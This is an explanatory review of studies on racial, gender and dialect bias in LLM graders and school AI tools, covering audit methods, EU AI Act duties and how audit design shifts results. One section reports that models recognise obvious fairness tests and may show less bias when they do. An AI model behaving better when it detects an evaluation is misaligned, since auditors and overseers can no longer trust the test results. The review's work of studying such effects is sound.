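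The lack of a dialect penalty is encouraging but not conclusive. The standardised answers still contained misspellings and often other features of the dialect, so the two versions differed much less than Jadhav and colleagues' rewrites did. At least one correction also changed the mathematics. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than" $12, and the standardised version says that anyone can pay more. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to 0.09 points, so the analysis could have missed a penalty of a tenth of a point. The interval is about as wide as it would be if the two sets of answers had come from different students, so comparing two versions of the same answer seems to have added little precision.

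Results may differ for essays. Siedahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 penalised African American English in essays, though slightly less than human graders did. Describing the dialect in the prompt reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

### Why the subject and the rubric matter

A grader can check whether x = 4 solves an equation, however the student phrases it. An essay has no single answer to check, so the grader relies on an overall impression, which includes the wording. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that training makes LLMs' grades depend even more on wording, because the training data is mostly formal text and its informal language comes mainly from forum posts and other casual writing, which the models may associate with low quality.

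But all the original mathematics answers in their test were correct. Style might matter more when a solution is half finished and the grader must decide whether the student understood the method. Darley and Gross's raters showed bias only when a performance was ambiguous.

The rubric probably matters as well as the subject, because one LLM-based system largely ignores style when scoring answers to questions with no single correct solution. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examined software that scores answers to questions such as how two friends could have planned a group project better. A version of GPT-5 checks each answer for particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A separate formula, fitted to human ratings, then converts these findings into a score from 1 to 5.

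Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real responses and scored them again. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, enough to make a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. Simplifying the responses from grade level 10.5 to 4.7 (the US school year needed to read them, estimated from sentence and word length) lowered it to 3.00, though part of that drop may reflect lost content, since the simpler versions were also shorter. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they did not try slang, dialect or non-native phrasing. Still, their design is promising, because style has less room to affect the score when the grader looks for listed behaviours than when it is asked for a mark out of ten.

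Using a newer model doesn't by itself explain the system's robustness. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), several LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 504 anonymous research papers. Another LLM had rewritten each paper in several styles, with instructions to keep the content the same. Confident wording had a strong effect on the reviews. Phrasing typical of native or non-native writers had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. That effect may have been smaller because the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors and were much closer to ordinary academic English than "2x is becoming 8".

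Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the main result as a reward for confidence, but it could equally be a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions, so they differed far more from the originals than the confident versions did. Careful students could lose marks in the same way for writing "this might suggest", although a research paper is very different from a school essay.

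### Standard English as the default

LLMs may also favour standard English when they are not grading. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets. Each model saw the beginning of a tweet and chose between two continuations with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models chose the standard continuation 76 to 89% of the time after a standard beginning, but chose the African American English continuation only 30 to 44% of the time after a beginning in African American English. The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

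The format may exaggerate the preference, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model sees both dialects together. A second test on the tweets avoided this and was closer to grading, because the models labelled each version separately as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 13 to 48% of the tweets got a different label in standard English, even after the researchers excluded cases that a change of meaning in translation might explain.

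Writing in a dialect does not have the same effect as stating an identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia. Users who stated that they were Black got more refusals, and answers slightly further from the original text, than users who wrote their request in African American English. The dialect was one sentence composed by the researchers, and the task was not grading, so this is weak evidence of how a real student would fare. But it is a reason to test dialect directly instead of assuming that a test using stated identities covers it.

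### Steering the model

Activation steering was the most effective of several remedies that the tweet study compared. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which activation steering changes. The researchers gave each model 7,000 tweets in both dialects and subtracted its state for the standard version of each tweet from its state for the African American English version. The average of these differences is a direction that represents the change of dialect.

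They then looked for the layers that mattered most. They scrambled the model's representation of the dialect words, restored its original state at one layer at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved it back towards the dialect. During use, they shifted the state at the four most influential layers:

h′ = h + βwv

Here *h* is the state at a layer, *v* is the dialect direction scaled to a length of 1, *w* is the layer's share of the influence, and *β* is the overall strength. Suppose the state had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 1 and a share of 0.5 would then change the state to (2.3, 1.4).

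The table shows how much more often the models matched a beginning in African American English after each remedy.

| Remedy | Increase in matching continuations |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 2 to 6 points |
| Instructions with examples | 5 to 10 points |
| Further training on matching continuations | 6 to 12 points |
| Activation steering | 18 to 24 points |

Steering raised the share of matching continuations to 50–66%, still well below the figures for standard English. It also made the positive and negative labels 4 to 14 points more consistent across dialects, but even the best model gave 14% of tweets different labels. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

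Nobody has shown that this would make grades fairer. A grader should give the same mark in either dialect, which is a different aim from continuing a tweet in its original dialect. Kwako and Ormerod propose removing from the scoring features whatever predicts a student's group, which is closer to what grading needs. They did not test this, and they warn that it may make the scores less accurate. Both methods also require access to the model's internal numbers, which schools using a commercial LLM online do not normally have.

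### What anonymous marking can fix

Schools should still remove names and labels before an LLM grades an essay. This takes almost no effort, and both changed the models' feedback in Tan and colleagues' test. But schools should keep their own record of who wrote each essay, because without it they can't check whether some groups get lower marks than their work deserves.

Anonymizing answers does not remove slang, dialect or non-native phrasing. A school could have another program rewrite every answer in standard English before grading. This might be reasonable in mathematics if the rewriting were reliable, though the example of the $12 payment shows how it can go wrong. With essays, the LLM would be grading prose that the student did not write.

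Separate marks for argument and language would suit essays better. The teacher could decide how much language should count, and a student who lost two points for slang would know why. A teacher can test whether the argument mark is independent of style by rewriting a few graded essays informally and resubmitting them.

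## Checks on tools used in schools, courses and by the public

A teacher using a school product never sees the full prompt that reaches the LLM. The company has usually chosen the model and added its own instructions and filters, and it may change any of these without notice. Tests of the model alone are therefore limited evidence about the product. Four checks came closer to ordinary use by testing finished products or by using real students' work and real users' requests.

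### Behaviour plans from two teacher assistants

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed four AI assistants for teachers: Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a moderate risk overall. It tested for racial bias in behaviour intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond to a student's disruptive behaviour.

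Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave Gemini and MagicSchool the same prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with names that suggest a white student and 50 times with names that suggest a Black student, half of them male and half female.

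Common Sense Media concluded that the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with reinforcement for desired behaviour. Kareem's plan called for defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programmes, said that each plan for a Black-coded name had looked pretty good to him on its own. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole sets, which a teacher with one disruptive student has no reason to do.

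These quotations don't fully support the word "punitive". An immediate response to aggression need not be harsh, and Lakeesha's plan also includes reinforcement. To compare severity, readers who could not see the names would have to rate every plan, but neither Chalkbeat nor Prothero reports such ratings or says how many plans differed. With fifty plans in each set, the test could also reliably detect only large differences. If half the plans for white-coded names recommended de-escalation, the share for Black-coded names would have to be as low as about 23% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

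Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the findings. In their published replies, neither company said how many plans it generated or which names it used, and a company that compared ten plans of each kind could easily miss a real difference. A repeat of the MagicSchool test may also run on a different model, because MagicSchool uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and says it updates its choice as needed.

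While it investigated, Google also switched off the shortcut in Google Classroom that offered to "Generate behavior intervention strategies". Teachers could probably still get these strategies by asking Gemini directly, since it will draft many documents on request. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found in January that the school version of Gemini would still write notices removing a student from school, without the context such a notice needs. Gemini handled obvious stereotypes well, but when a tester asked for fraction problems with an African setting, it put all of them in villages.

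MagicSchool relies more on the teacher. Its behaviour tool displays warnings and review steps, and the company says every educator agrees not to enter students' names. If teachers keep to that, the names in this test would never reach the model. But the company sets a looser rule on its quality page, where it lets districts decide whether to use student information for "personalized use cases".

The same page describes daily evaluations that cover bias, among other things, but gives no results. MagicSchool has been more open about reading level. After an outside analysis found that only 66% of texts from one of its tools matched the requested grade, MagicSchool ran the same 100 cases on nine tools and reported that the original findings were "directionally correct". A similar report on the name test, with the prompts and counts, would be far more useful than a statement that nobody could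 replicate the test.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate behaviour plans with AI, regardless of bias, because a good plan draws on several sources of information gathered over a long time. A plan written from two sentences about a student could be useless even if it were unbiased.

### Grades in a Chilean engineering course

A retrospective audit takes the grades or comments that real students have already received, adds information about the students' backgrounds and compares the groups. Unlike the name test, which used invented students, it needs no artificial prompts, but a gap between groups may come from differences in the students' work rather than bias.

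In *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, Carú and Calderón (2026) audited a tool that graded 55 students in an information systems course. The developers built it on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that the university ran on its own computers, and trained it further on 1,240 pieces of work graded by experienced instructors. The tool graded each submission from 1 to 7, the usual Chilean scale, and wrote comments. It never received a student's gender or background. The researchers later matched its output to students' answers on an anonymous form about gender, Indigenous identity and weekly working hours. They used working hours as a rough sign of financial hardship.

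The table shows the main results. The last column gives the smallest true difference that a comparison with those group sizes would have an 80% chance of detecting (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Groups compared | Students | Result | p | Detectable difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 23 and 32 | Average grade 5.82 and 6.61 | 0.032 | 0.8 |
| Indigenous and other students | 6 and 49 | Comments' fit with the rubric (1 to 5), 2.9 and 3.8 | 0.041 | 1.2 |
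| Working 20 hours or more, and less | 19 and 36 | Technical detail in comments, 0.14 and 0.22 | 0.038 | 0.8 |

The audit could therefore easily have missed a medium-sized effect. To detect a *d* of 0.2 with the same reliability, it would have needed nearly 400 students in each group. The comparison for Indigenous students is especially fragile. If the comments for one of the six Indigenous students had scored 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by half a point, more than half of the gap.

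Significant differences found in small samples are also exaggerated. With six students in one group and 49 in the other, an ordinary test comparing averages gives a significant result only if the observed gap is at least 0.87 standard deviations. If the true gap were 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result would overstate its size more than fourfold.

None of the three results stays significant after Carú and Calderón correct for three comparisons, which raises the smallest p-value to 0.096. That correction may be too mild, because they describe at least four measures (grade, length of comments, fit with the rubric and technical detail) and three ways of grouping the students, which makes at least 12 possible comparisons. In the table, they report a different measure for each grouping. Correcting for 12 comparisons would raise the smallest p-value to 0.38.

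A more basic problem is that the published figures contradict each other. The averages and spreads of the grades imply a *d* of 0.91 between women and men and a p-value of about 0.002, which would remain significant after correcting for 12 tests. But the paper prints a *d* of 0.48, which in groups of this size would give a p-value of about 0.09. The printed p-value of 0.032 matches neither. The row on working hours has a similar problem and is also mislabelled. It gives the measure as fit with the rubric on a scale from 1 to 5, but includes a score of 0.14, which is below the scale's minimum. The text elsewhere describes this result as one about technical detail. Until someone checks the original grades, the evidence for a gender gap could be anything from strong to almost nonexistent.

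If the gap is real, the women may have handed in weaker work that term, or the tool may have undervalued good work. Two instructors checked the tool's accuracy by grading 124 pieces of work. Their grades correlated with the tool's at 0.86, but the paper does not break this down by gender. Carú and Calderón note that women's and men's answers were about equally long. This rules out length as the explanation, though length is a poor measure of an engineering answer. The instructors could grade the same 55 submissions without seeing the names or the tool's grades. If they found the same gap, the tool would at least be no harsher on women than they were.

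Even then, the instructors might favour the same kinds of answers as the tool. In the work used to train it, 78% of the high-scoring answers had a concise, technical style, so the model may have learned from human grading to reward that style. Of the 42 students who answered a survey, 79% doubted that the system was objective, and one thought it had wrongly judged a narrative explanation with local examples to lack rigour. These responses don't establish bias, but a simple test would be to rewrite a few good answers as narratives, without changing the analysis, and have the tool grade both versions.

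Carú and Calderón conclude that a local, open model can reproduce existing inequities. They may well be right, but their data are inconclusive. The audit shows that a single course provides little evidence about its smallest groups, so a university that wanted an answer would have to pool results from many courses that use the same tool.

### Mathematics skill judged from tutoring sessions

UPchieve, an American nonprofit whose volunteers tutor low-income students online, wanted an LLM to estimate a student's mathematics skill from the transcript of a tutoring session. It first checked whether the estimates would be less accurate for some racial groups. Unlike the Chilean audit, its study, *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, had an independent measure of each student's skill. It used students from an earlier trial who had stated their race and taken STAR Math, a standardised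 test scored from 0 to 1,400.

The researchers kept only sessions that took place within a week of a STAR test, lasted at least 15 minutes and contained at least 15 messages, with at least 50 words from the student. That left 66 sessions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then estimated the student's STAR score from each transcript. If a model underestimated Black students' scores by 100 points and white students' scores by 20, for example, this would suggest bias even if Black students scored lower on the real test.

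UPchieve used an analysis of variance to compare the errors. This tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than expected from the variation within the groups. UPchieve found no significant difference for either model (p = 0.88 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 for Claude 3 Opus).

The study had little chance of detecting a difference between groups unless that difference was large. Its published statistics imply that the comparison for GPT-4 Turbo included only 46 sessions across five groups, or about nine per group. With nine sessions in each of two groups, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

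UPchieve also reports some patterns that were not statistically significant. Averages were similar for Black and white students, about 7% lower for Hispanic and Latine students, and about 15% lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic or Latine. Asian students did worst relative to white students. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the constant UPchieve added to all the errors to make them positive. If two groups' average errors were −40 and −60 points, adding 200 would give 160 and 140, a gap of 12.5%. Adding 400 would give 360 and 340, a gap of 5.6%. The gap in points, which is what matters to a student, is 20 in both cases.

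UPchieve acknowledges that the study is exploratory and names a better method for a future one, an equivalence test. The school or company first decides how large a gap it would tolerate, say 30 STAR points, and then has to show that the plausible range for the true gap lies entirely within that limit. A small study normally fails this test, whereas a company can "pass" an ordinary test simply by collecting too little data to detect a gap.

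The comparison with STAR also has limits. A session on linear inequalities shows only a small part of what a student knows, and students tend to ask for help with their weakest topics. The models could not see the whiteboard that students and tutors worked on. Any bias in the STAR test would also distort the comparison, since UPchieve treated the test scores as correct.

UPchieve also read the models' explanations and found that they tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at mathematics, whether or not this was true. UPchieve suggests that this might hurt students from cultures that value modesty. It could also hurt any group whose members have learned to doubt themselves. The models commented on engagement and professionalism, although the prompt instructed them to consider only mathematics. They also sometimes gave the same session different scores on different runs.

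These problems are easier to test for than racial bias. A researcher could insert "I'm so bad at math" into 66 transcripts, have the models score both versions, and measure how much the remark lowers the scores. Because each transcript would be compared with its own altered version, even a small sample would be informative. UPchieve planned a counterfactual audit with transcripts rewritten in African American English and in a mixture of Spanish and English, but the models wrote such stereotyped dialect that the researchers abandoned the audit.

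UPchieve later launched Progress Reports, which rates a student's session, forecasts their performance on upcoming class assignments and recommends topics to practise. To reduce bias, it drew up a list of safeguards, such as rubrics, repeated scoring and a second model that checks the first one's assessment for bias. These measures are sensible, and several would make the scores more reliable for everybody. But UPchieve writes that with them in place its main questions "have shifted from equity to impact", which seems premature after such a small study. It plans to collect more test scores and demographic information from users, which would allow a proper test.

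### Names in ChatGPT requests

In 2024 OpenAI released a study of whether ChatGPT responds differently to the same request depending on the user's name, which the chatbot may have from an earlier conversation or from the user's settings. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), the version published at a conference, calls fairness towards the user "first-person" fairness. Most earlier research concerned people whom an institution judges with AI, such as job applicants. First-person fairness applies to a student who asks ChatGPT about fractions, because she is the user. When a teacher uses a chatbot to write a student's behaviour plan, the student is more like the job applicant, because the teacher is the user and the student never sees the conversation.

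*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* compares the responses chatbots give when the first message of a stored chat is replayed under different user names. It covers six models and millions of interactions, with 66 kinds of task, two genders and four races. In one example from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", an ambiguous abbreviation. The chatbot took it to mean early childhood education when the user was called Jessica, and electrical and computer engineering when the user was called William.

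OpenAI used another LLM, GPT-4o, to compare the responses, because people could not read millions of pairs and doing so would have exposed users' private conversations. GPT-4o was given a request and two responses, and assessed whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. It also described how the responses to different groups tended to differ. People rated a sample of the pairs to check its judgements.

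A judge of rare events needs to be extremely accurate. If the chatbot follows a harmful stereotype in one pair out of 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs, the judge will flag about ten harmless pairs for every real case. Some pairs will also look stereotyped by chance, because a chatbot that ignores names may happen to suggest nursing to Jessica and engineering to William. One remedy is to have the judge rate every pair again with the names swapped. Chance matches should occur equally often in both directions, so they should cancel out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other, while a real tendency to follow the stereotype remains.

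OpenAI reports that users' names led to responses with harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task in older models. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, had the highest rates. Response quality did not differ between groups. The study found that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for better responses, greatly reduced these biases.

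A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user but amounts to 1,000 responses in every million. It is also an average over ordinary requests, most of which give stereotypes little opportunity to appear. For example, a user who asks for the boiling point of water will get the same answer under any name. Both this result and Common Sense Media's can be right. They may look so different because Common Sense Media tested a single task, chosen as one where bias seemed likely and harmful.

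GPT-4o's ratings matched people's more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race and ethnicity, so the results on race deserve less confidence. As with software that scores reading, high agreement means little if almost none of the checked pairs contained a stereotype. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as the models it assessed, so it may have learned to overlook the same things. Using a judge from another company, or having people check more of the ratings on race, would be a useful safeguard.

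The definition of harm matters even more in education. The study found that users with female names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often than users with male names. One simpler response would hardly count as a harmful stereotype, but a girl who used ChatGPT for homework every evening might miss a lot of technical vocabulary over a year. The study could not have detected this because it examined only the response to the first message and did not measure learning.

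Outside researchers can copy this method, including the model judge, but they don't have the stored chats. Common Sense Media could test the product as any teacher would, but could not see which requests teachers actually make. To produce a finding that both sides would accept, a company would need to let outsiders run their tests on its real requests, with names and other private details removed.

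### Who has to test

Few schools could run such tests themselves, so much depends on what the law requires of developers. The US Department of Education's 2025 guidelines on AI did not directly address bias, according to Chalkbeat. The European Union's AI Act goes much further, but its main duties for educational software do not apply yet.

The Act places the strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers software intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. It also covers software for deciding admissions, assessing what level of education a person should receive and detecting cheating in tests.

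The Chilean grading tool would almost certainly count as high-risk if a European university adopted it. UPchieve's Progress Reports probably would too, because they evaluate a student's work and recommend what to practise next. A behaviour plan generator is harder to classify, because it neither assesses learning nor decides on admission. A general chatbot like ChatGPT is not normally high-risk just because students use it for homework. These duties may therefore not apply at all to the two products in which testers changed users' or students' names.

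Developers may also argue that their tools are exempt. The AI Act exempts some listed systems that only carry out preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, unless they profile people, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). MagicSchool, for example, describes everything its software writes as a draft for the teacher to review. That description might help a company claim the exemption, but the developer of a tool that rates individual students from their records would struggle to show that it doesn't profile them.

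The duties for high-risk AI systems in uses like these were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

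Once the duties apply, Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers to check their training and testing data for possible biases, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty covers data management and doesn't prescribe any particular audit, so a developer could examine its essays carefully and still never check whether the word "Black" in a prompt changes the system's comments. Detailed standards could close that gap by specifying tests of the finished product.

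Testing for bias can require data that European data protection law normally restricts, such as students' ethnicity, religion or health. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the 2026 amendment added, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data as an exception, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the legal basis for such processing. In January, the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep it limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

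The first condition in the EU's *Art. 4a AI Act* for using specially protected data to look for bias is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A developer who can find a bias by swapping invented names has no grounds for collecting real students' ethnicity. But swapping names would have revealed nothing about the Chilean tool, which never received them. Only real records could show whether it treated Indigenous students' work differently, so its developer would have a good case for using them. Even with permission, though, a developer whose records include only six Indigenous students would have too few to test for bias reliably. Gender and working hours are not specially protected, so ordinary data protection rules would cover them.

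## How the design of an audit affects its result

An audit for bias can have a grading tool score essays one at a time or choose the better of two. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that switching between separate scoring and comparison can reverse the apparent direction of bias. The study gave 14 LLMs requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, under names that suggested the claimants' race and gender. When the models rated each request separately from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the same models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below White ones, and Black claimants had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

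These gaps are tiny, but an auditor who collected only ratings would report favouritism towards minorities, while one who collected only rankings would report a penalty for Asian claimants. If this happens generally, two audits of the same educational tool could disagree only because they used different formats.

### Rating one applicant or ranking four

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names, ten per racial group, on each of 12 applications per field and changed nothing else. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked applications in sets of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

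Before collecting any data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would change direction between ratings and rankings. They found no sign that it did. The estimated difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. They had also planned 36 comparisons: four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men) in each of three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

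A study too weak to detect an effect would also produce 36 null results, so Vohra and Ravikiran ran equivalence tests to see whether they could rule out effects as large as Lukk's. UPchieve proposed the same method for its own next study. Vohra and Ravikiran call the results conclusive for ratings in all three fields and for rankings in hiring. For rankings in lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, well above the 0.067 they were testing for, so a penalty of that size remains possible.

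Even the conclusive findings are limited. Ratings in hiring still favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, and the data are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.084. The result for hiring rankings depends on 600 sets of applications that the researchers added after seeing their first estimate. It also concerns Black applicants, whereas Lukk's clearest ranking penalty was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models declare ties, so they acknowledge that part of the original reversal may come from forcing a model to choose.

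### Whose work comes first

The order of the list had a clearer effect. The first applicant in a set gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings. The data don't establish that order matters more, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

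Schools already use LLMs to compare students' work. In comparative judgement, judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of writing, and software combines their choices into a scale. Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, found that LLMs did better with this method than when scoring single essays against a rubric. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 British secondary schools, most of which let AI make 90% of the judgements.

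In an earlier test, No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds. Swapping the order of the two stories changed 23% of its decisions, and the model tended to favour the second story. In the company's records, human judges chose the left-hand script 51% of the time, so they hardly favoured either side. They could still have been inconsistent, since a judge who guessed would also choose the left-hand script about half the time.

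Newer models are less affected by the order of the texts they compare, but the effect remains. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation of the free software package pairwiseLLM, reports tests on 190 pairs of short texts. With one of its prompts, swapping the texts changed between 6% and 18% of decisions, depending on the model and its settings. Some models favoured the first text and others the second, so an auditor can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount.

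The layout of the prompt can also affect the result. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLMs choose between summaries of news articles that were similar in length and content. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article. A teacher comparing two pupils' summaries of a passage might therefore get a different winner by moving the passage from the top of the prompt to the bottom. Letting the models answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before answering reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

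If essays are presented in random order, order effects make grading less reliable without favouring any group. They cause bias when the order is related to a characteristic of the students. For example, a teacher who pastes in essays alphabetically by surname always puts Adams ahead of Zhou. An auditor who always lists Emily before Lakisha could mistake a preference for the first essay for a preference for white students. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that No More Marking had the AI make every decision twice for this reason in a trial with 5,251 pupils.

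When a teacher submits a whole class's essays at once, the score each essay gets can depend on the rest of the batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give the example of a pupil who correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance. A small Qwen model marked the answer correct when it was alone in the prompt, but only partly correct in two of three random batches of 25 answers. Across five small models, reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two tasks, marking short answers and spotting harmful comments. For four larger models, the range was 6% to 15%. Overall agreement with human markers hardly changed, so an accuracy check would have missed this. An auditor who changes the name on an essay must therefore keep the rest of the batch and its order the same.

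The order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), LLMs scored stories and summaries on several criteria at once, and in 58 of 60 tests the score on a criterion depended on its position in the list.

### Ties and recognised tests

If a teacher submits the same essay four times, under the names Emily, Lakisha, José and Mei, and asks a model to rank the copies, the sensible answer is a four-way tie. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave that answer every time. The researchers also showed the models the earlier ranking requests and asked what their purpose had been, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one.

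| What the model ranked | Ties | Called it a fairness test (multiple choice) | Called it a fairness test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One application with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

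Lukk found a similar pattern with money. When models divided $10,000 among people whose appeals differed only in the name, most split it equally nearly every time, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, the gap was $121. One explanation is that models detect an obvious fairness test and show less bias than usual. Another is that an equal split is the right response when the appeals are otherwise identical.

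The models also tied applicants who differed only in their hobbies, so they don't give ties only when race differs. But they labeled those sets as fairness tests too, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from recognizing a test or from the applications being otherwise identical. Either way, a tie is little evidence of how a tool would rank Emily's essay against a different essay by Lakisha.

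An auditor can test for bias by rotating names across essays. With four names and four essays of different quality, the auditor includes all four essays in each prompt and needs four prompts to put every name on every essay once. No single prompt looks like a test of bias, but across the four prompts each name gets the same mix of strong and weak work.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate how well models recognize a fairness test. When given multiple-choice answers, the models identified 74% of the sets in the last row as fairness tests, although those sets contained no racial contrast. When they had to describe the purpose themselves, they did so for only 5%. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently prompted many models to choose it.

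Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own checks, in which they reworded the instructions for some hiring applications. Their schedule had put Black-coded names on weaker applications more often, so one new wording seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 standard deviations against Black applicants. Under the original wording, the applications with Black-coded names averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with white-coded names. The gap disappeared when every application carried each group's names equally often. An audit of essay feedback would have the same flaw if Lakisha's name appeared on more of the weak essays.

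### Dialects side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested three LLMs on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They already rated the standard versions more favorably when they saw one tweet at a time. When they saw both, most of the gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about half on average. In that format, DeepSeek-V3 gave the standard tweets an average of 3.31 out of 5 for articulation and the dialect tweets 1.83. For intelligence, the averages were 2.89 and 2.30.

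Two pupils in a science class might report the same observation. One writes "The plant by the window is taller", and the other leaves out "is", as speakers of African American English often do. A model that reads one report at a time may give both full marks because the observation is right. If it reads them together, the missing word is the only difference between them, and the model may mark them differently because of it.

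The size of the amplification is uncertain. When the dialects were named, the published prompt always put the standard tweet first, so the order may have contributed to the amplification. Llama-3.1 8B refused about 40% of requests to rate a single tweet but 11% of requests to rate a pair, so its results in the two formats cover partly different tweets. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the amplification when the prompt didn't name the dialects.

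Still, the tweet study and Vohra and Ravikiran's can both be right, because they changed different things. Vohra and Ravikiran changed the name on an application and left the rest the same, so a model that judges the qualifications should give the same answer. The tweet study changed the dialect, which is part of the text being judged. It also asked about articulation and sophistication, which many readers would judge partly by wording, though wording doesn't justify different ratings of intelligence. Vohra and Ravikiran instead asked which applicant should have priority, and they tested newer models. Running both tests on the same models would show how much each of these differences matters.

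### From hiring decisions to feedback

The order effects are the most directly relevant to education, since schools already use LLMs to compare students' scripts. The dialect result is a good reason to test such comparisons on students' own writing, though it concerns tweets and personality traits, which are quite different from essays and marks.

Vohra and Ravikiran detected no name effect, but this result applies much less well to feedback tools. Their models returned only numbers. In hiring, for instance, the shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. A feedback tool writes a paragraph or more, and it can change the balance of praise and criticism without changing the score, as Croft's human evaluators did. A tool could therefore pass a test like Vohra and Ravikiran's and still give a student named Lakisha fewer suggestions than one named Emily.

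In a ranking, one applicant can move up only if another moves down, whereas feedback on one essay need not affect feedback on another. An audit may therefore find a penalty in rankings that does not appear in comments on single essays.

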